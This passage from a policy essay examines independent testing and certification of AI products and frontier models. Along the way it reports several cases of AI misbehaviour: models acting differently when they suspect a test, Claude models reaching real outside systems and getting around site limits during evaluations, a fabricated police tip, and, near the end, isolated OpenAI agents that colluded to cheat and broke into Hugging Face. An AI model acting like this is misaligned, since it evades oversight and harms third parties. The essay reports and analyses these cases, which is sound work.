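New York has announced a center similar to the institutes Hatheway proposed. Governor Kathy Hochul said on 10 November 2026 that the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research would independently test frontier systems, do scientific research and train safety experts (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), will run it. The funding is $30 million from private donors and $25 million from SUNY and the state, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), which quotes a Politico article. More than 80 researchers are due to contribute. They will study whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes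 New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026).

New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to submit detailed safety frameworks. Hochul's office hopes that the centre's researchers will scrutinise them. The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), so the state needs the help.

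University researchers funded by public money and donations should find it easier to criticise a developer than would a firm that hopes the developer will hire it again next year. They could judge whether a company's risk limits make sense by reading its framework, but they would need access to an unreleased model to find out whether it exceeds those limits. The governor's office hopes they will get that access, but they have no right to it. They would also lack most of the secret knowledge that gives federal testers an advantage.

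### Whether public testing displaces private firms

Free government tests could take work away from private assessors. If CAISI examines a model's hacking ability at no charge, the developer has less reason to pay a private firm for a similar test. Private firms are most likely to lose work in national security, where they would also know less than the government.

But governments can be customers of private assessors as well as competitors. In 2023, the task force that became the UK institute announced partnerships with several outside groups, including Apollo Research and the team that later became METR. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so private assessors don't have to build their own. Under the federal plans described earlier, the Department of Commerce would license IVOs, so officials would supervise private assessors rather than replace them.

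A state that hires private assessors gives them income that doesn't depend on pleasing a developer, but it may be an unreliable client. The abolition of DSIT shows how quickly a department can disappear. An assessor that had trained ten specialists for a government contract would be in trouble if the next minister cancelled it.

Public testing therefore seems likely to limit private testing for weapons and cyberattack risks, but to have little effect on the market for testing ordinary products. For example, no public body has offered to test an AI claims agent by settling several hundred insurance disputes itself and comparing its answers with the agent's.

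### Developers answering for their own products

Another view is that the developer should be responsible for the harm its product causes, because nobody knows the model as well. The developer has the training data, the unreleased versions and the records of how customers use the product, and it is the only party that can repair the model. If it must pay for the harm, it has a strong reason to use this knowledge. An outside assessor may weaken that reason, because a company with a favourable report can blame the assessor when something goes wrong. On this view, the software company should have to explain in court why its claims agent rejected a valid claim, and a certificate should not excuse it from liability.

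Developers of frontier models already publish many of their test findings in system cards, documents released with a new model. A card typically describes what the developer tested, how well the model did on tasks related to weapons and hacking, how often it deceived people or obeyed hostile instructions, and what precautions the developer took as a result. Some cards also include results from outside testers.

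Much of this information would not exist without the developer. The software company behind the claims agent could read in a model's card how often it obeyed instructions hidden in documents, and choose a model that resisted them well. But the developer decides which tests to run, how hard to try to make the model fail and how much of the results to publish. Two developers may test for the same danger in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare. And a card describes the general model, so the insurer can't learn from it how the agent handles a dispute about a burst pipe.

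### The White House accord

The American government's main response to the safety failures of 2026 relies on the developers. On 29 September, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among them.

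The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

| Layer | Its task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the model's abilities and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways |
| Internal team | Check that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes the problems it finds |
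| Independent external auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company fixes problems |

This structure is sensible in theory, because the auditor's findings are harder to suppress when they reach board members as well as the managers who want to release the model.

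The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open turning the measures into law later. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord also does not define who may act as the auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with very different levels of rigour. One might pay a firm to read its policies for a week, while the other might let a team spend three months trying to get a model past its controls. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) makes the broader criticism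 that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The administration has since pressed the companies to do more. In October its AI task force told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December the six companies accepted deadlines. Each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

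The companies may hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor could help write the standards during that month, but it would then have to judge controls it had helped design.

Still, the accord may give private assessors up to six very large clients, a year before the first compulsory audits in Illinois. A policy of trusting developers could therefore create paid work for assessors sooner than any law that requires it. The amount of work depends on what the companies decide to buy.

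### Where developer responsibility falls short

A company may know about a danger and still not act on it. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people at OpenAI were able to spot the problem themselves, and an outside audit would have helped mainly by making their warnings harder to ignore.

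Other evidence is more favourable to the developers. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have publicly disclosed incidents from their own testing, including four in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. However, outsiders cannot know how many incidents the companies missed or left out.

Liability has a limit too, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $200 billion. A precaution that halves the risk costs $500 million. It prevents expected damage of:

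0.0005 × $2 trillion = $1 billion

so it is worth buying for society as a whole. But the developer can lose at most $200 billion, and its own expected saving is:

0.0005 × $200 billion = $100 million

A developer that cared only about money would not buy the precaution.

The gap is smaller for richer companies. OpenAI, for example, was reportedly seeking funding in September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. But much of that value would probably disappear after a catastrophe, before the victims could collect any of it.

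Small harms mostly escape liability too, because few victims sue. Developer responsibility works best when a loss is large enough for the victim to sue and small enough for the developer to pay, such as when a supplier's AI agent wrongly pays out £2 million of a business customer's money. Someone other than the developer has to check for harms outside that range.

### The case against early certificates

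The Center for Democracy and Technology does not oppose outside assessment, but it worries that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's law on audits of hiring software, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

A certificate could protect a company without making its product safer. The company could show the certificate to a court as evidence of care, as California's SB 813 allows, or cite it when a regulator proposes stricter rules. It could also benefit from what accountants call the expectations gap, where people believe an audit guarantees more than it does. Desai, who works in the trade, concedes this danger.

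False comfort from a certificate can do harm even when the assessment improves the product. Suppose the claims agent wrongly rejects 3,000 valid claims a year and the insurer's staff catch 40% of these mistakes in review, so 1,800 reach customers. The software company then has the agent certified, and the testing leads to repairs that cut the mistakes to 2,400. But the certificate reassures the insurer, which cuts back its reviews. Staff now catch only 10% of the mistakes, and the number reaching customers rises to 2,160.

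| | Mistakes by the agent | Share staff catch | Mistakes that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 3,000 | 40% | 1,800 |
| Certificate, fewer reviews | 2,400 | 10% | 2,160 |
| Certificate, break-even | 2,400 | 25% | 1,800 |

These numbers are invented, and different ones could easily give the opposite result. If staff still caught more than 25% of the mistakes, customers would be better off with the certificate. The result depends on how much buyers relax their own checks, which a certifier can influence by stating on the certificate what nobody tested.

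### Whether standards can grow out of practice

Defenders of early certification, like supporters of compulsory audits, answer that good standards come from use. Underwriters Laboratories began certifying products before building codes required it. Waiting also has drawbacks, because companies will keep selling AI products in the meantime, and buyers without a certificate may trust a familiar brand instead.

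The White House accord includes a version of this idea, since the signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. That could produce standards fairly soon, but the companies under audit would write them. The groups that signed ARI's letter had a similar worry about the government's framework, that the largest developers would know and influence the rules while everyone else was excluded.

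Standards improve with practice only if failures come to light. If an insurer's certified AI agent makes too many mistakes, angry customers will complain within months, and the certifier can then find out what its tests missed. Early certificates for such products are therefore a reasonable experiment. Catastrophes are too rare to provide this feedback, so people might not discover that a certificate is worthless until one happens.

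Assessors can also gain experience without certifying anything. The British institute publishes findings about models and leaves others to judge them, and a private assessor could likewise report what it tried, what it found and what it could not examine. Such a report is harder to use in marketing than a certificate, so developers may pay less for it. Legislators could withhold legal protection until certified products had a record of causing less harm. California took a step in that direction when it dropped the presumption in favour of certified developers.

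## Whether the tests are good enough to certify on

Insurers, licensed auditors and government testers would all depend on pre-release tests to predict how a product will behave in use. The prediction can fail because the test measures something other than what it is named for, because the system detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, or because the product is used under conditions the test left out.

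### Tests that measure something else

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the quality its makers want to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. It also applies to a language model's "reasoning" or "harmlessness".

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) looked for such evidence in 445 benchmarks for language models. The researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences up to 2024 and kept those that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Then 29 experts answered a fixed set of questions about each one.

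| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned concepts that researchers dispute. Another problem is that many benchmarks use whatever material is easily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that pupils sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. An insurer would make the same mistake if it tested its claims agent on disputes from a training course, where every file contains all the facts a handler needs.

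These percentages are rough, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also covers only research benchmarks, not the private tests that assurance firms sell. A benchmark may be valid even if its makers never argued that it was, but a certifier relying on it needs that argument and would have to supply its own for almost half of the benchmarks reviewed.

Single metrics can be just as ambiguous. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), on a Singapore programme in which outside firms tested AI products, warns about "faithfulness", a common measure of whether an answer matches its source. Some versions check that the source supports each statement, while others check only that the source doesn't contradict it. Suppose the claims agent writes that a customer ignored a leak for months, but the file gives no dates. The statement would fail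 the stricter check and pass the looser one. Two assessors could therefore both report 98% faithfulness but have measured different things.

Counting wrongly rejected claims avoids most of this, because the count is very close to what the insurer wants to know. A score for "fairness" or "robustness" needs much more justification before anyone should certify on it.

### Scores that depend on the set-up

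Every model runs inside software called a harness. The harness controls which tools the model can use, what it remembers between requests and how much earlier text it can draw on, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains.

The set-up used to test a model can change its score a lot. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent into interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in November 2026, but only in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. In the standard set-up, the same model scored 70.3%. The gap was wider for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% in one set-up and 62.7% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and The Next Web.

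The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so its scores are better for comparing models. Scores from the adapted harness give a better idea of what a company could achieve if it built suitable software around the model.

For the claims agent, the relevant harness is the one the insurer will use, with its actual files, tools and instructions. Tests for dangerous abilities are different, because a model passes them by scoring low. A weak harness lowers the score, so the model looks safer than it would be if an attacker used it with better software. A developer that wants to pass has little reason to look for that software.

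*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes a joint test of one model by American, British and Singaporean government institutes, in which small differences in method had a large effect on results. A certificate therefore has to specify the test set-up as well as the model, or a second assessor cannot check it.

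### Models that recognise tests

By 2025 researchers had found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned explicitly about whether it was being trained or evaluated. According to the Indian financial news site Upstox, the company found a "moderate effect" on behaviour, with the model generally following safety expectations more closely when it suspected a test.

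A larger test doesn't solve this. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of cases when it suspects a test and in 6% of cases otherwise, and that it recognises half of the test cases. The testers will measure:

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 6% = 4%

The model breaks the rule 6% of the time in real use, where it never detects a test. Ten times as many test cases would narrow the margin of error around the 4% measured in testing, making the testers more confident in an estimate that is too low.

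Developers partly address this by making test cases more realistic, comparing the results with the model's behaviour in limited pilot releases, and using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for signs that it suspects a test. Anthropic cited all three methods when it argued that test recognition was not preventing it from learning about important problems in Opus 4.6. In its April 2026 risk report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic similarly judged that the model could not deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. These arguments are reasonable, but in both cases Anthropic was judging the quality of its own tests.

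Researchers can also test auditors by giving them a model with a known fault. In "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur", listed on its *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026, Anthropic trained models to sabotage the company openly and checked whether its usual audit methods would expose them. Catching an open saboteur is a minimum requirement, and the methods could still miss a model that hides its intentions well.

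Outside evaluators can rely less on tests if they also read records of what a model did outside them. Anthropic has given METR access to such records for an investigation of several incidents.

The problem is probably smaller for the claims agent than for a frontier model in a contrived moral dilemma, because test disputes can look exactly like real ones. The insurer could mix them into the agent's normal queue, or have both the agent and staff decide live disputes but count only the staff's decisions. Either way, the agent would have few clues that it was being tested.

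### When a test reaches real systems

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the internet was real. One outside partner had built all of these evaluations, so assessors face this risk as well as developers.

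Finding the incidents was also difficult. Anthropic's initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Less serious events can happen in tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact".

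In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip from a fictitious witness. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police later confirmed the tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators.

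Anthropic attributed most of the actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The false tip fits this explanation less well, since Claude appears to have just been producing example content. Assessors therefore have to plan for harmless-looking tasks that go wrong as well as for models that persist when they should stop.

Anthropic had already tightened its tests by then. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October findings, the company also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

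This makes testing safer but less realistic. An agent that sees only copies of websites never encounters the odd pages and faults of real ones, and it may detect that they are copies. An assessor of the claims agent would do best to start with dummy bank accounts and mailboxes, then watch the agent handle a few real claims with a person approving each action. That takes secure test systems, staff to monitor them and probably insurance against accidents, which makes it more expensive to become an assessor.

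### What Singapore learned from testing real products

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot is one of the few public attempts to test finished products. AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, launched it in February 2025. The pilot brought together 17 organisations that used or sold products built on large language models, and 16 firms that specialised in testing such products. About half were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places. The products included a hospital tool that summarised medical reports, a bank's email writer and an airport chatbot. Each product had to be live or on its way to release, and an outside firm had to test the product itself, not just its underlying model or the company's procedures.

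The firms rarely used ready-made benchmarks except to look for harmful content. They mostly wrote test cases for the particular product, simulated unusual situations, or attacked the product. Most used a few hundred cases, which gives only a rough error rate, though two firms used tens of thousands or more. Many tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. This suggests a basic outside test is affordable for a medium-sized company, at least when its own experts are available to help.

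The main difficulty was finding or creating realistic test data, which participants had trouble doing in 13 of the 17 cases. Some also lacked access to the product's inner workings, and in three cases the product's answers varied so much that testers struggled to repeat their results. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, said human experts were essential at every stage.

Changi General Hospital's product shows what those experts add. It extracts facts from a patient's reports and recommends follow-up checks. The testing firm Softserve compared the extracted facts with a doctor's version, then applied the official medical guideline's decision rules to those facts to see whether they led to the product's recommendation. This can reveal whether a bad recommendation came from a misread report or a misapplied rule. A general score for summary quality might not reveal either fault, because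 it may give the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report no more weight than any other detail.

However, the organisers chose not to see the test results. They wanted to learn how companies test, and companies were presumably more willing to take part if nobody collected their failures. The pilot therefore shows that outsiders can test real products within weeks, but not how well the products performed or whether the tests predicted later mistakes. Nearly all the products were already in use, at least with a limited group, so a follow-up study could compare each firm's findings with the errors users encountered.

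It also isn't clear whether another firm would have reached the same result. The Changi Airport chatbot had two testers, but they used different methods to look for different faults. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants asked for standards under which two testers of the same system would get the same result, and for a scheme to accredit testers.

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, continues to match companies with testers and focuses more on agents, which only a few of the original products used. Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* also covers a sandbox that the Singapore government runs with Google to test agents. IMDA's testing guidelines grew out of the pilot too. The draft covered four risks, and the 2026 version adds the risk of biased decisions.

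Resaro, one of the pilot's testing firms, has since worked with the non-profit Partnership on AI on a quality index. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes rating products for a particular use on a five-level scale, with repeated assessments instead of a one-time certificate, which suits products that change often. But a rating of four is useful to an insurer only if products rated four make fewer mistakes than those rated three, and checking that requires follow-up data that the pilot did not collect.

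### What a certificate can claim today

Current methods are good enough for narrow certificates. For the claims agent, an assessor could reasonably sign the following statement:

> Version 4.2 of the agent, with the instructions in use on 1 November 2026, wrongly rejected 30 of 1,000 valid home insurance claims chosen at random from this insurer's 2026 files. With 95% confidence, its error rate on such claims is below 4.1%. We did not test motor claims or claims written in languages other than English. This certificate lapses if the model, instructions or tools change.

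The statement avoids most of the problems above because it counts the mistakes the insurer cares about, in the insurer's own set-up. It still assumes that the claims handlers judged the files correctly, that the agent did not recognise the test and that next year's claims will resemble this year's. The insurer can check the last assumption by having staff review a small sample of live decisions every month.

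An assessor can also certify a red-teaming effort, for example that four specialists spent 80 hours trying to make the agent exceed its payment limit and failed. This is useful, but like any red-teaming result, it doesn't provide a failure rate.

Calling the agent simply "safe" on a certificate is a much broader claim than either of these. Estimating an error rate requires a sample from a defined set of cases, and nobody can list all the situations that "safe" is supposed to cover. For a general-purpose model, those situations include uses that customers haven't invented yet and attacks with software that the testers never had. The Center for Democracy and Technology similarly distinguishes assurance of simple systems in well-defined uses from tests of complex systems with many possible uses and harms.

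Developers of frontier models can still make bounded claims. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models Anthropic had in use in summer 2025 acting on their own, against the company's intentions, in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an independent review by METR. The claim is much narrower than a claim of safety because it covers particular models, a period and a kind of harm. But it rests on an argument, not a measured rate. A certifier could honestly say that it had checked the argument and found no serious gap, but another expert might still put the risk higher.

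Narrow certificates can be expensive. If the software company sells its agent to 50 insurers with different files and settings, it may need 50 local checks. Assessors would have plenty of repeat work, but the company might prefer a cheaper certificate with a vaguer claim. Testing the parts that all 50 versions share would reduce the cost, and each insurer would then pay only for a smaller test on its own disputes.

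### Certifying before the science is complete

Defenders of certification can reply that other industries began certifying products without perfect tests. Underwriters Laboratories started work long before engineers understood how materials fail as well as they do today. A certifier can work without a full theory of failure as long as good products pass its test more often than bad ones.

This is a good argument for certifying products like the claims agent now, provided the certificates promise only a little. It is a weaker defence of any particular test. Unlike a lamp tested in 1894, an AI product can recognise that it is being tested, and a software update can change it a month later. A wrongly rejected claim is also easier to overlook than a fire, so somebody has to look for failures in certified AI products and check whether they are less common than in uncertified ones.

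A fair comparison would take random samples of finished decisions by certified and uncertified agents, and have claims handlers recheck them without knowing which agent made them. Counting complaints would not be enough, because a certified company may have a better complaints system and so record more of them. Suppose uncertified agents wrongly reject 4% of valid claims and certified ones 2%. A study would need roughly 1,140 valid claims from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the certified agents' rate were 3%, it would need about 5,300 from each. At 20 minutes a claim, rechecking would take about 760 hours in the first case and 3,500 in the second. The study would also need many different agents, since a thousand decisions by one agent reveal little about the others.

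Even a clear difference between certified and uncertified agents might come from the companies rather than the certificate, because careful companies are more likely to apply. A certifier with too few staff to assess all 60 applicants at once could draw lots to pick 30 for this year and assess the rest next year. If the early group's agents then made fewer mistakes during the first year, the likely reason would be the assessment and the repairs it prompted.

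To find out whether the test itself predicts failure, researchers would also need the scores of agents that did badly, and would have to track the ones that companies released anyway. Certifiers usually publish only the passes, so insurers that can see both test reports and claims may be best placed to do this.

Catastrophes caused by frontier models are too rare for such a study. Researchers could instead count smaller failures after release, such as attacks that get past a model's safeguards, and check whether models with better test results had fewer of them. If they did, that would be only indirect evidence about the worst cases, because a disaster may come from a kind of failure that nobody has been counting.

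## Whether assessors can be independent, competent and see enough

Even a good test needs somebody to run it properly and report the result honestly. The software company behind the claims agent would normally choose and pay its own assessor, decide which files the assessor may see, and be free to hire someone else next year. Most certification and auditing works this way, in AI and elsewhere. Assessors often say that their reputation keeps them honest, a claim researchers have tested in another industry.

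### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

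Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. This happened under rules that looked fairly strict. Auditors needed degrees in relevant sciences and a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

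The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for a different system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

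| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat readings that could affect the auditor | None | 20% of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

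The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. The researchers argue that the parts depended on each other, and an invented example with the claims agent shows why. Suppose an assessor expects to earn £60,000 in profit from the software company over the next four years, and an unfavourable report carries a 50% chance of losing the client. An honest unfavourable report then costs the assessor £30,000 on average. If a second team rechecks 20% of assessments and spots a dishonest one 80% of the time, a dishonest assessor has a 16% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed £187,500 to make honesty more profitable (0.16 × £187,500 = £30,000). If a neutral body assigns and pays the assessor, the £30,000 cost disappears and a much smaller penalty is enough. But without rechecks, an assessor with a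 guaranteed fee could skip the work.

### How much of this applies to AI

The Gujarat system would suit the claims agent quite well. A neutral body could assign the assessor and have a second panel of claims handlers settle a fifth of the test disputes again. With 500 disputes, the second panel would settle 100, which would take about 33 hours at 20 minutes each.

Rechecking assessors' work would be much harder with frontier models. Two laboratories that measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two competent assessors may honestly disagree about whether a developer has done enough to prevent a catastrophe. A different answer on a recheck doesn't prove that the original assessor was careless or dishonest, and paying assessors for agreement would encourage them to guess what the checker will conclude.

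Random assignment also needs many assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If only three firms could assess a frontier developer, each would expect to get the same client again soon, and a developer might object to an assessor that had just spent months inside a competitor.

The fall in pollution depended on both the auditors and the regulator, which could fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off. An accurate report on an AI company may change little if nobody has to act on it, as would often be the case under the Illinois law.

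Even in the reformed audits, the auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly for the day. A software company could similarly give the assessor a specially prepared version of its agent. Drawing a random sample of last month's live decisions would make this harder.

### Loosening the tie to the client

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat reform. It calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee AI auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to audits. Developers could no longer choose a lenient auditor, and auditors could give an unfavorable report without worrying about their next contract. The four recommendations do not include rechecks, so these would have to be part of the government's oversight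 of audit firms.

The fee structure is opt-in, which may be the plan's main weakness. A developer that expects a bad result could stay out, unless buyers or insurers start to insist on participation. In Gujarat, by contrast, the law required plants to submit an audit, though about 30% of those in the study didn't in any given year. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. This supports its case for private auditors, but it's also a reason to worry about the clearinghouse, since an administration in dispute with a developer could try to influence which auditor that developer gets.

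Conflict-of-interest rules are easier to introduce. Illinois and California already have some, though the White House accord does not define independence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose all financial relationships with developers, that standard contract terms make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. Such rules can stop an auditor from owning a client's shares or negotiating for a job with the client. The client still pays the auditor's fee, however, so Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

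Rotation forces the client to change assessors every few years. It shortens the relationship an assessor has to protect, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting. An auditor who had to leave one plant could still use a reputation for leniency to win work at another. Rotation is also expensive for complicated AI systems, because each new assessor has to learn how they work.

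Some organisations, such as METR, refuse developers' money. AVERI, the non-profit where Brundage works, promotes audits of frontier developers and takes no cash from them, but it has accepted their API credits (free use of their models through a programming interface). Such credits are hard to avoid entirely, because assessors can't test a model without using it and large tests cost a lot. AVERI has also accepted a donation from AIUC, which sells certification and insurance for AI agents. AIUC has a stake in AVERI's message because it would benefit if more companies thought they needed an audit.

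Donations can probably support a few groups that study the most dangerous models, but they could hardly pay for checks on thousands of claims agents and hiring tools. Most assessors of ordinary products will therefore keep charging someone, and who pays them will matter more than whether they are paid at all.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An assessor with no financial ties to a company can still reach a wrong conclusion if the company controls what the assessor sees. Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessments of frontier AI use only public information and public products. Developers who allow deeper access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. These developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

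The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditor examines and relies on | What it can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | How that system behaved, if the company's information is right | Yes. This is the best of current practice |
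| AAL-2 | More non-public information and a broader view of the company's risks, with less reliance on its statements | Whether claims about the company's safety practices stand up to checking | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with still fewer things taken on trust | Conclusions about the whole company, with greater confidence than at AAL-2 | No |
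| AAL-4 | The same range, with enough direct verification to detect deliberate concealment | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

Suppose a developer says that it tests every model for help with biological weapons before its own staff start using it. At the lowest level, an auditor could test one model and read the company's summary of earlier tests. With AAL-2 access, it could interview the staff who ran those tests and compare their records with the dates on which employees first used each model. This would expose many careless mistakes and some false claims, but it might miss a model the company had left out of its records. To rule that out, the auditor would need, for instance, to account for all the computing power the company used and verify that nobody had run an undeclared model on it.

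Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI. They expect audits to become more expensive at higher levels, so demanding the highest level for everything would make little sense. The insurer can check much of what matters about the claims agent by looking at its own disputes, and it has little need to rule out a conspiracy at the software company.

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Training methods are worth a lot of money, and a careless auditor could leak a model or instructions for misusing it. The paper suggests letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices, or using AI to summarise material that the developer can't share directly. The summaries would also need checking, because they may leave out evidence the auditor needs.

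The levels are a proposal, not an established standard. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research, Fathom and AIUC. But they also know current practice first-hand, so their admission that the two highest levels are out of reach is fairly credible.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

A recent case shows how much an outside team can learn with unusually good access, and how much it can still miss. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into software using a particular security flaw. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, worked together on ways to cheat, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate.

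METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that two METR researchers and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent at OpenAI's offices. They had planned two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. METR took no payment, though it used free API credits worth about $400,000.

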